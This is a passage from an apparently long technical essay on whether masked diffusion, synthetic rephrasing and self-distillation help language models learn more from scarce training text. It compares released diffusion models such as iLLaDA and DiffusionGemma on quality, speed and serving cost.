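| C4 web text | 0.827 | 0.828 |

Code accounts for a third of the average gain over 16 kinds of text. The human text came from educational web pages, but the rewriter's own training set included large collections of code. Rewriting made no difference on ordinary web text. The large gains therefore seem to come from knowledge the rewriter passed on, although the new model also beat the rewriter on 10 of the 16 kinds of text using about a tenth as much training compute.

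### Gains without outside knowledge

To test whether new forms help by themselves, researchers need a generator trained on the same text as the new model. Kim and colleagues used self-distillation for this in their 2025 study. They trained a 300-million-parameter teacher on 200 million tokens, had it generate text without a prompt, and then trained a student of the same size on a mixture of real and generated text.

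The teacher had no information beyond the original text, yet the student reached a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size. This matched the estimated limit for a single well-regularised model of any size and was almost as good as the later result from 32 rephrasings by Llama.

One theory is that self-distillation combines the teacher and the student into a small ensemble. The 2026 experiments fit this theory. As the ensembles grew, those made of self-distilled models approached a limiting loss of 3.32, almost the same as the 3.31 for ordinary ensembles. Rephrasing lowered that limit by at least 0.12, so it has a benefit that averaging several models doesn't.

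Roberts and colleagues ran a similar test of rephrasing, with 5 billion tokens of human text. For each of four model sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, they trained a rewriter of the same size on one pass over this text. To teach the rewriter to follow instructions, they also trained it on 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model, which at about 7 million tokens could add little outside knowledge.

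At every model size, the best mixture of human and rewritten text gave a lower loss than the best run on human text alone. For the largest model, the best share of rewritten text was 13% with enough compute for 3 passes over the human text and 71% with enough for 24. But on question-answering tests, human text alone was better with compute for up to 6 passes.

These budgets include the compute used for rewriting but not for training the rewriter, which adds the equivalent of one more pass. The baseline models, trained only on human text, may also have been weak. They overfitted at budgets of more than 3 passes, whereas Kim's largest models, with much stronger weight decay, did best with 8 passes despite having far less text per parameter. More regularisation might therefore have reduced the advantage of rewriting, as it reduced the advantage of diffusion.

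### Model collapse

Training on a model's output can make the next model worse, a problem known as model collapse. Generated text tends to be less varied than human text, and if each model learns only from the previous one, more variety disappears each time. Some researchers have argued that even a little synthetic text is harmful, and Kang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1% was enough to harm a small model. Their own runs were much larger and showed no such damage from rephrased text, although the results for generated textbooks were largely consistent with model collapse.

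Developers can avoid collapse, at least over one generation, by keeping real text in the training data. Kim and colleagues call this crucial to their self-distillation result. The experiments provide less evidence about what happens over many generations of models, each trained partly on the output of the last.

Keeping real text in the mix also requires identifying it, which is getting harder now that AI writing is common on the web. Roberts's group used only web archives from before 2023. This reduces AI text but also excludes everything people have written since.

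### Masking and rephrasing on the same facts

Prabhudesai and colleagues see random masking as implicit data augmentation, and rephrasing text is an explicit form of it. If a model learns the same things from both, diffusion models should gain little from rephrased text.

In *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) varied both the training objective and the use of rephrased text. They fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on a small amount of new material) using 94 Wikipedia articles about events in 2025 and 100 short biographies of invented people. The rephrased copies, ten per article and five per biography, kept the information in its original order.

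The team then asked forward questions, which follow the order of the text, and backward questions, which reverse it. For the biographies, a forward question might ask where a named person was born, while a backward question gives such details and asks for the name. The scores are the percentage of words in the correct answer that appeared in the model's answer.

| Questions | Autoregressive, original text | Autoregressive, with rephrasing | Diffusion, original text | Diffusion, with rephrasing |
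|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, forward | 37.7 | 68.5 | 90.8 | 90.0 |
| Wikipedia, backward | 28.2 | 39.6 | 77.8 | 78.5 |
| Biographies, forward | 12.1 | 96.2 | 89.2 | 99.1 |
| Biographies, backward | 0.2 | 0.1 | 69.6 | 85.7 |

On the Wikipedia articles, rephrasing helped the autoregressive model a lot but barely helped the diffusion model, as one would expect if rephrasing and diffusion training were substitutes. On the biographies, however, the diffusion model gained 10 to 16 points from rephrasing, so the two methods overlap only partly.

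Masking also taught the diffusion model to work back from a person's details to the name. The autoregressive model almost never did this, however many rephrased versions of the biography it trained on. On Wikipedia, its backward score rose to 62.8 when the rephrased copies also changed the order of the information, but this was still below the diffusion model's score without any rephrasing.

Pan's group then adapted masking to the autoregressive model by putting a masked copy of each document in the prompt and training the model to write out the original. Without rephrased text, the model scored 98.0 on forward and 93.0 on backward Wikipedia questions, better than the diffusion model. The gain disappeared when they replaced the masked copy with random tokens, so the benefit came from restoring the text.

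The experiment is limited as evidence about pretraining because it tests how well models absorb a small set of new facts, not how well they learn a language from scratch. The two models, Llama 3.1 8B and the diffusion model LLaDA 8B, differ in their earlier training as well as their objective.

### Whether masking is simpler than rewriting

Ni and colleagues argue that masking is a simpler way to create variety than rewriting, because a diffusion model needs only random noise. Rewriting, they say, needs a complicated pipeline designed by experts and may not improve a model evenly.

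Masking does take less data preparation than rewriting. Moonshot's pipeline uses a range of prompts, splits long documents into chunks, rewrites the chunks in sequence, and checks the result against the source. Masking requires none of these steps and can't introduce false statements. But a rewriting pipeline can be fairly simple. Roberts's group used four prompts and, for its largest run, an existing public collection of rewritten text. Rewriting also requires no change to the model or the software that runs it, while Ni's group lists less mature software among the drawbacks of diffusion.

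Rewriting text uses far less compute than diffusion training. By the formula from Roberts and colleagues, a model with 8 billion parameters could rewrite 100 trillion tokens, roughly all the good web text in the forecast, using about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 1% of Grok 4's training compute. Diffusion multiplies training compute by at least 100, according to Ni's estimate for repeated text. The rewriting estimate optimistically assumes that chips work as efficiently when generating text as when training, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters.

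The concern about uneven improvement has some support. In the largest run by Roberts's group, rewriting greatly improved predictions of code but did not improve predictions of ordinary web text. But diffusion's gains were also uneven across the two sets of programming problems in Ni's code experiment.

Masking is therefore simpler mainly for developers who have already accepted diffusion's compute requirements. Others can add masking to an autoregressive model. Doing so roughly doubled the compute per training step for both Pan's and Xu's groups.

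### Combining synthetic text with diffusion

Synthetic text can reduce repetition of human text. Suppose a developer has 100 trillion tokens of human text and wants to train on 400 trillion. Without synthetic text, this takes 4 passes over the human text. If 30% of the training text is rephrased, the human part shrinks to 280 trillion tokens, or 2.8 passes. Diffusion has almost no advantage at either number of passes.

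A developer with more compute could instead add synthetic text so that it can repeat the human text more often, as Kim and colleagues did when they made 32 passes. The synthetic text helped keep their autoregressive models from overfitting, as fresh text did in the mixtures that Sedova and colleagues tested. Using synthetic text this way also leaves less overfitting for diffusion to correct.

Diffusion might still help where rewriting no longer does. In Kim's experiments, the gain from simple rephrasing levelled off at around 32 versions. Masking could provide more variety if those versions had become too similar, but it would add little if the model had already learned most of what the documents could teach it.

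A developer could also use diffusion to train on the same synthetic text many times, but generating new versions usually takes so little compute that this is unnecessary. For the 22-billion-parameter model in the Roberts study, generating a token took about 5% as much compute as training on it.

Masking is more clearly useful where no good rewriting model exists. Kim's group used Llama to rewrite text because models small enough to train on 200 million tokens can't reliably follow rewriting instructions. Developers working with robotics logs or very small languages might not find a suitable outside model either, but masking works on any sequence of tokens.

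Pan's fine-tuning results can't show how much the two methods overlap in pretraining. Kim, Kang and Roberts trained only autoregressive models, and the matched diffusion experiments didn't vary the share of synthetic text. A decisive experiment would vary both the type of training and the share of synthetic text. It could use the same 5 billion human tokens as Roberts's group, and a rewriter trained only on those tokens. Researchers would train ordinary autoregressive models, autoregressive models with masked inputs, and diffusion models, each with 0%, 30% and 70% of the text rewritten. They would need to tune regularisation separately for every combination, count the compute used for rewriting, and use the exact diffusion loss instead of the upper bound.

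If rewriting and masking are substitutes, the benefit of masking should shrink as the share of rewritten text rises. If they work independently, their effects should multiply, so a multiplier of 1.5 from rewriting and 1.3 from masking would give about 1.95, compared with only 1.5 if they overlapped completely. On the forecast's trend, that difference would move the date when public human text runs out by less than four months.

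## What developers have built with diffusion, and why

Most developers that have released diffusion language models since 2025 made them by converting autoregressive models that were already trained, and they usually give speed as the reason. A company short of text would instead train a diffusion model from scratch and repeat its text many times, so the conversions are some evidence that these developers were not trying to solve a text shortage.

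An autoregressive model runs its whole network once for every token it writes. A diffusion model predicts many tokens in each run, so it can finish a text in far fewer runs. Users notice this speed, but it is unrelated to how much text the model needed in training.

### The first commercial systems

Google released Gemini Diffusion in May 2025 as an experimental demo with a waiting list. The announcement, Google's *Gemini Diffusion is our new experimental research model* (2025), emphasises speed and mentions continuing work on lower latency for all Gemini models. The model's web page, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Diffusion*, also lists greater control and creativity as aims. It reports a speed of 1,479 tokens a second, plus 0.84 seconds of overhead. The model roughly matched Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite at programming, but scored 40.4% to Flash-Lite's 56.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science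 questions. Google DeepMind does not give the model's size or describe its training text.

Mercury, from the startup Inception, was the first commercial diffusion language model, according to Kuleshov and colleagues. It produces more than 1,000 tokens a second for each user on standard graphics chips, a speed that previously required specialized chips. Inception released Mercury 2 in February 2026 but has not disclosed its size. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University also aimed for speed, and the subtitle of *Seed Diffusion* (2025) includes the phrase "high-speed inference".

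### Systems with published training details

More is known about the models that developers have released for download. The original LLaDA, described in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), was an attempt to show that a capable language model need not be autoregressive. A team at Renmin University of China and ByteDance built its successor, iLLaDA, which is described in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026). This is a different group from Ni's in Singapore. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (Fu, Whalen and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's models, and the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes Google's.

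| System | Parameters | Starting point | Further or total training text | Main stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 8 billion | from scratch | 2.3 trillion tokens | an alternative to autoregressive models |
| iLLaDA | 8 billion | from scratch | 12 trillion tokens | closing the gap with autoregressive models |
| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion | 3, 8 and 14 billion | Ministral 3 | 1.3 trillion tokens, 0.3 trillion of them with diffusion | speed |
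| DiffusionGemma | 25 billion | Gemma 4 | under 10% of Gemma 4's training tokens | speed |

The 8-billion-parameter LLaDA models were trained from scratch. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) reports that the largest model in the family, with 100 billion parameters, was converted from an autoregressive model, so all the models in this group with more than 8 billion parameters are conversions. Kuleshov's survey incorrectly lists the whole LLaDA family as trained from scratch.

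### iLLaDA

iLLaDA is the better test of diffusion as a way to learn from text, because it owes nothing to an earlier autoregressive model. Nie and colleagues trained it with random masking throughout, on five times as much text as the original LLaDA. They compared it with Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model from Alibaba. Scores are percentages.

| | LLaDA | iLLaDA | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
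| Pretraining text (trillion tokens) | 2.3 | 12 | 18 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 65.9 | 74.8 | 71.9 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 49.7 | 71.3 | 63.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.3 | 81.9 | 78.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 35.4 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 40.0 | 57.8 | 63.6 |
| Average of eight tests | 51.1 | 63.9 | 63.3 |
| Average of seven tests after instruction tuning | 54.5 | 67.1 | 77.1 |

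Before instruction tuning, iLLaDA matched Qwen2.5 with two thirds as much text. Two years of progress in selecting text could explain the result, since Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in 2024 and the two models learned from different collections of text. The comparison therefore doesn't show that diffusion is 1.5 times as data-efficient. Nie's group also rated multiple-choice answers by a measure of the model's confidence instead of the usual bound on their probability, which added 0.6 points on one of the eight tests and 2.3 on another. Without those gains, the lead over Qwen2.5 would shrink from 0.6 points to about 0.3.

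One likely reason iLLaDA did so well, even though diffusion models learn slowly from fresh text, is that it is heavily overtrained, with almost 1,600 tokens per parameter. In the Chinchilla law as Muennighoff's group fitted it, having so few parameters adds about 0.17 to the loss of a model this size, while having limited text adds only 0.04. Even if a diffusion model learned a tenth as much from each token, its loss would rise by only about 0.05. iLLaDA's performance is therefore weak evidence for or against the data efficiency of diffusion models.

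Nie and colleagues did repeat one kind of text when training iLLaDA, the example prompts and answers used in instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Good examples are much scarcer than web pages. The team trained the model on 25 billion tokens of them for 12 epochs, or 300 billion tokens in all. Scores on mathematics and exam questions generally kept rising with more epochs, and the team stopped at 12 only because it was short of compute.

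Nie's group connects this to the experiments by Prabhudesai's and Ni's groups, so the data-efficiency argument has had some influence on a released model. But the group didn't tune an autoregressive model on the same examples for comparison, and 12 epochs is within the range of 8 to 32 that worked best for well-regularised autoregressive models in pretraining on small datasets. The group says its study as a whole lacks a fully matched autoregressive comparison because it spent its compute on the long pretraining run. That run was small by frontier standards, using roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's compute.

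### DiffusionGemma

Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma from a finished version of Gemma 4, a mixture of experts that uses 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters for each token. It first trained the model on uniform diffusion, which replaces tokens at random instead of masking them. The model learned this on blocks of 256 tokens, using the clean text before each block as context. Google DeepMind then combined reinforcement learning with training to produce good answers in fewer steps.

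The model starts with a block of 256 random tokens. In each step it predicts all of them, keeps the predictions it is most confident about, and replaces the others with new random tokens. Kept tokens can still change in later steps. The process stops when the predictions are confident and no longer changing, usually after about 12 steps. The model then moves on to the next block.

Each run of DiffusionGemma's network yields 19.7 finished tokens on average and takes 13.6 milliseconds, which gives about 1,450 tokens a second for a single user on one Nvidia H100 chip. Gemma 4, the autoregressive version of the same model, generates 204 tokens a second on the same chip. Multi-token prediction, in which a small helper model drafts a few tokens and the main model checks them all at once, raises that to 303. DiffusionGemma is nearly five times as fast as this well-optimised version.

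DiffusionGemma's speed reduces the quality of its output. Because the model can still write from left to right, readers can see in the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* where the losses arise.

| Test | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, left to right | DiffusionGemma, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
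| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 82.6 | 78.8 | 77.6 |
| Tau2 Retail (customer-service tasks) | 85.5 | 75.4 | 71.5 |

The converted model loses 19 points on competition mathematics, 15 of them only when it writes by diffusion. On programming and exam questions, most of the loss occurs even when it writes from left to right, so the conversion itself seems to have caused it.

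In *DiffusionGemma*, Google's launch announcement, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) call the model experimental and recommend ordinary Gemma 4 wherever quality matters most. They suggest DiffusionGemma for uses such as editing text interactively on a single machine.

The technical report gives several reasons for the lower quality. Google skipped diffusion pretraining and started from autoregressive weights, the first stage was short, the second stage was aimed at speed, and design choices inherited from Gemma 4 may not suit diffusion. The lack of diffusion pretraining could be a reason to train a diffusion model from scratch one day, but the report calls the cost of such pretraining prohibitive.

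### What a converted model can show

A diffusion model converted from an autoregressive model inherits what that model learned from its training text. Dream, an earlier diffusion model with 7 billion parameters, was converted from Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had trained on 18 trillion tokens. Its developers added 0.6 trillion tokens of diffusion training. Dream averaged 61.4% on the eight tests in the iLLaDA comparison, compared with 63.9% for iLLaDA and 63.3% for Qwen2.5. Most of Dream's ability presumably came from the 18 trillion tokens, so its score doesn't measure how much a diffusion model would have learned from them.

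Kuiper and Bagheri (2026), in *BYOD*, converted four autoregressive models with 7 to 9 billion parameters into diffusion models by training small added components and leaving the original weights alone. Each conversion took at most 102 million tokens and about four hours on one rented chip. Their best model averaged 50.6% on nine tasks, close to the 51.9% of an instruction-tuned LLaDA, whose developers had used more than 20,000 times as much text. Because the original model already contained the knowledge, this result does not show a 20,000-fold gain in data efficiency.

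A company that wants faster generation can convert a model it already owns to diffusion for a small fraction of the original training cost. This makes diffusion easier to adopt, but it leaves the company little reason to pay for a diffusion model trained from scratch, unless it also wants to use less training text.

NVIDIA's researchers go further and keep the autoregressive objective during the conversion. Fu and colleagues say that diffusion models need substantially more data than autoregressive ones to reach comparable performance. This sounds like the opposite of Ni's finding, but it fits what other groups have found about fresh text, from which diffusion models learn slowly. The team's explanation is that diffusion training treats every word order alike, although language has a strong left-to-right structure. Their remedy is to train on both objectives at once:

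loss = autoregressive loss + 0.3 × diffusion loss

The factor of 0.3 makes the two losses similar in size. In a test on 25 billion tokens, adding the autoregressive loss raised the model's average score for writing by diffusion from 62.8% to 70.3%. Adding the diffusion loss barely changed the average score for writing left to right, which was 72.6% with it and 72.5% without.

This is similar to the mixture that Samuel and Charpentier recommend for repeated text, but at a much larger scale. It suggests that if text runs short, developers could use diffusion more cheaply by training an autoregressive model for the first several passes and adding the diffusion objective for later ones, when ordinary training has little left to gain. The conversions show that such a switch is practical, but not whether it would get much more out of text the model had already learned from, since their purpose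 was speed.

### The cost of running a diffusion model

Diffusion models can be faster than autoregressive models while doing much more arithmetic. Ni and colleagues estimate that a masked diffusion model needs 16 to 4,700 times as many operations as an autoregressive model to write texts of 16 to 4,096 tokens, assuming one step per token. An autoregressive model can store its calculations for earlier tokens, so it processes each token only once. A simple diffusion model reprocesses the whole text at every step, so a text of 4,096 tokens takes 4,096 passes over 4,096 positions. The ratio is therefore about equal to the length of the text, plus some extra for attention.

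Newer systems avoid most of this computation by writing in blocks, storing the calculations for finished blocks, and taking far fewer steps. DiffusionGemma processes 256 positions in each run and produces 19.7 finished tokens, or about 13 positions per token, so it does roughly 13 times as much arithmetic per token as an autoregressive model, not thousands of times as much.

A chip serving one user can do the extra arithmetic that diffusion requires in little extra time, because it spends most of its time moving the model's weights out of memory while its processing units sit idle. This is why a DiffusionGemma run over 256 tokens takes only 3.2 times as long on such a chip as a Gemma 4 run over a single token.

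Diffusion's advantage shrinks when many people use the chip at once. An autoregressive system can load the weights once and apply them to one token from each user's text, which keeps the processing units busy. Diffusion's extra arithmetic then takes time that the chip could have spent on other users. In Google's tests, Gemma 4 began to deliver more total text than the diffusion model at about 32 simultaneous requests. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag warn that diffusion can raise the cost of busy cloud services, which is how frontier companies deliver most of their models. NVIDIA's models switch to ordinary left-to-right writing when demand is high.

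The figure of 32 requests may rise. Google had not optimised the software for many users, and diffusion might do better with very long documents, because the chip has to read the stored context less often.

The software for diffusion is also improving quickly. *上海交大邓志杰：扩散语言模型，怎样才能又快又好* (Zhang, 2026) reports on a talk by Deng Zhijie of Shanghai Jiao Tong University about making diffusion models both fast and good. In one of Deng's examples, storing past calculations and accepting every sufficiently confident prediction raised the speed of an instruction-tuned LLaDA from 6.7 to 54.4 tokens a second, while accuracy fell by less than a point. This eightfold gain required no retraining, which suggests that the original software was much slower than it could have been. Deng also warned against judging speed only by the number of tokens per run, since each run can become slower.

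### Reinforcement learning

Frontier developers now spend much of their compute on reinforcement learning, so a new kind of model has to work well with it. The usual methods raise the probability of answers that earned a reward, which requires computing the probability the model assigns to each answer. An autoregressive model gives this exactly in a single run. This is harder with a diffusion model because it can write the same answer in many different orders, and there are too many to add up their probabilities.

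Kuleshov and colleagues describe two ways around this problem. One is an approximation that treats the tokens of an answer as independent. The other is a calculation that takes one run of the model and is exact for models that can write in any order, but approximate for the rest. The survey still lists the problem as open, along with the loss of quality when a model writes many tokens at once.

The comparison between iLLaDA and Qwen2.5 suggests how much this could matter. The two were about level after pretraining, but after instruction tuning iLLaDA was ten points behind, and 19 behind on both the MATH test and HumanEval. Nie's group attributes much of the gap to the reinforcement learning that Qwen2.5 received and iLLaDA did not. That is plausible, but the group did not test it, and the models were also tuned on different instruction examples.

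DiffusionGemma shows that the obstacle can be at least partly overcome. Its second training stage raised the average score on science and programming by 10 points and the number of tokens per run from about 5 to nearly 20. It also roughly halved the length of answers. Shorter answers are quicker, but the model loses some of the accuracy that comes from longer reasoning, which frontier developers have used reinforcement learning to increase. In the talk that Zhang reports, Deng described a method that rewards a model for being fast as well as correct. With seven tokens per run, the method raised accuracy on school mathematics from 71.2% to 87.5%.

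Kuleshov's group expects reinforcement learning to become a reason to adopt diffusion, because a model that writes faster can make more attempts in the same time. But reinforcement learning usually generates many attempts at once, much like a busy cloud service handling many users, and DiffusionGemma loses its speed advantage under those conditions. Diffusion may still help when a few very long attempts delay the rest.

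### Whether a frontier developer would switch

The best argument for switching to diffusion is that compute is growing much faster than the supply of text. In Ni and colleagues' view, autoregressive training uses chips efficiently but gets less out of the text than it could. That tradeoff gets worse as chips become cheaper and text scarcer. A company that expected to run short of text before compute would have a reason to accept a method that uses compute less efficiently.

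Developers can already get diffusion's speed by converting an autoregressive model, so pretraining with diffusion is only worthwhile if it learns more from the same text. The measured gain over a well-tuned autoregressive model is small or absent.

Research on continuous diffusion, which adds noise to numerical representations of words instead of hiding or replacing the words, almost stopped after 2023. Dieleman, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggests in *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026) that one cause may have been a 2023 estimate that one such model was 64 times less efficient to train than an autoregressive model, but calls this highly speculative. Ni estimates that masked diffusion is at least 100 times less efficient than autoregressive training on heavily repeated text.

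A frontier company also has easier ways to get more out of limited text. It can increase weight decay, hide part of an autoregressive model's input during training, or have a model rewrite documents, and none of these requires new software for serving the finished model. It would probably try them all before risking its largest training run on diffusion. Kuleshov and colleagues say that, as of October 2026, nobody has scaled diffusion language models to the parameters, compute and data of frontier models.

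Memorisation is another drawback of heavy repetition. Ni and colleagues call for stricter safety and privacy checks on models trained this way, especially if developers haven't removed every duplicate from the text. A model that can reproduce its training text could cause a frontier company legal trouble with publishers as well as privacy problems.

Specialised models are a more promising use of diffusion, because their datasets are small enough for a company to afford hundreds of epochs of training. Privacy is a greater concern with clinical records, which are scarce mainly because they are confidential, than with code.

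Diffusion has succeeded in biology for reasons other than a shortage of training text. Developers have trained the protein model ESM3 with masked diffusion at up to 100 billion parameters, and Nucleotide Transformer on more than a trillion tokens of DNA. Kuleshov's group says diffusion suits this field because such sequences have no natural left-to-right order and because researchers need to design molecules with chosen properties.

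Partial adoption therefore seems more likely than a complete switch. A company might convert some of its models to diffusion for customers who need quick answers, or add a diffusion loss late in training, while still doing most of its pretraining autoregressively.

### What public releases cannot show

Public releases are a limited guide to what large companies are doing, and Google's periods of silence about diffusion did not mean it had lost interest. Willison (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, notes that Google made no further announcements about Gemini Diffusion after the 2025 preview until the research resurfaced a year later as DiffusionGemma. According to the technical report, the same group had already worked out its method of writing in blocks in a June 2023 manuscript that it never published.

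The stated motives may be misleading too. Speed is easy to demonstrate and useful to anyone who downloads a model, so a company would advertise it whatever its other reasons for using diffusion. Better use of scarce text would mainly benefit the company, which might prefer to keep that advantage secret.

The output of a deployed model might not show how it was trained. Users could recognize a pure diffusion model if it produced text in blocks at unusual speed. But a model trained on both the diffusion and autoregressive objectives can write from left to right, and so can an autoregressive model trained with masked inputs. If a frontier company were already using masking to get more from repeated text, its customers would have no way to tell.
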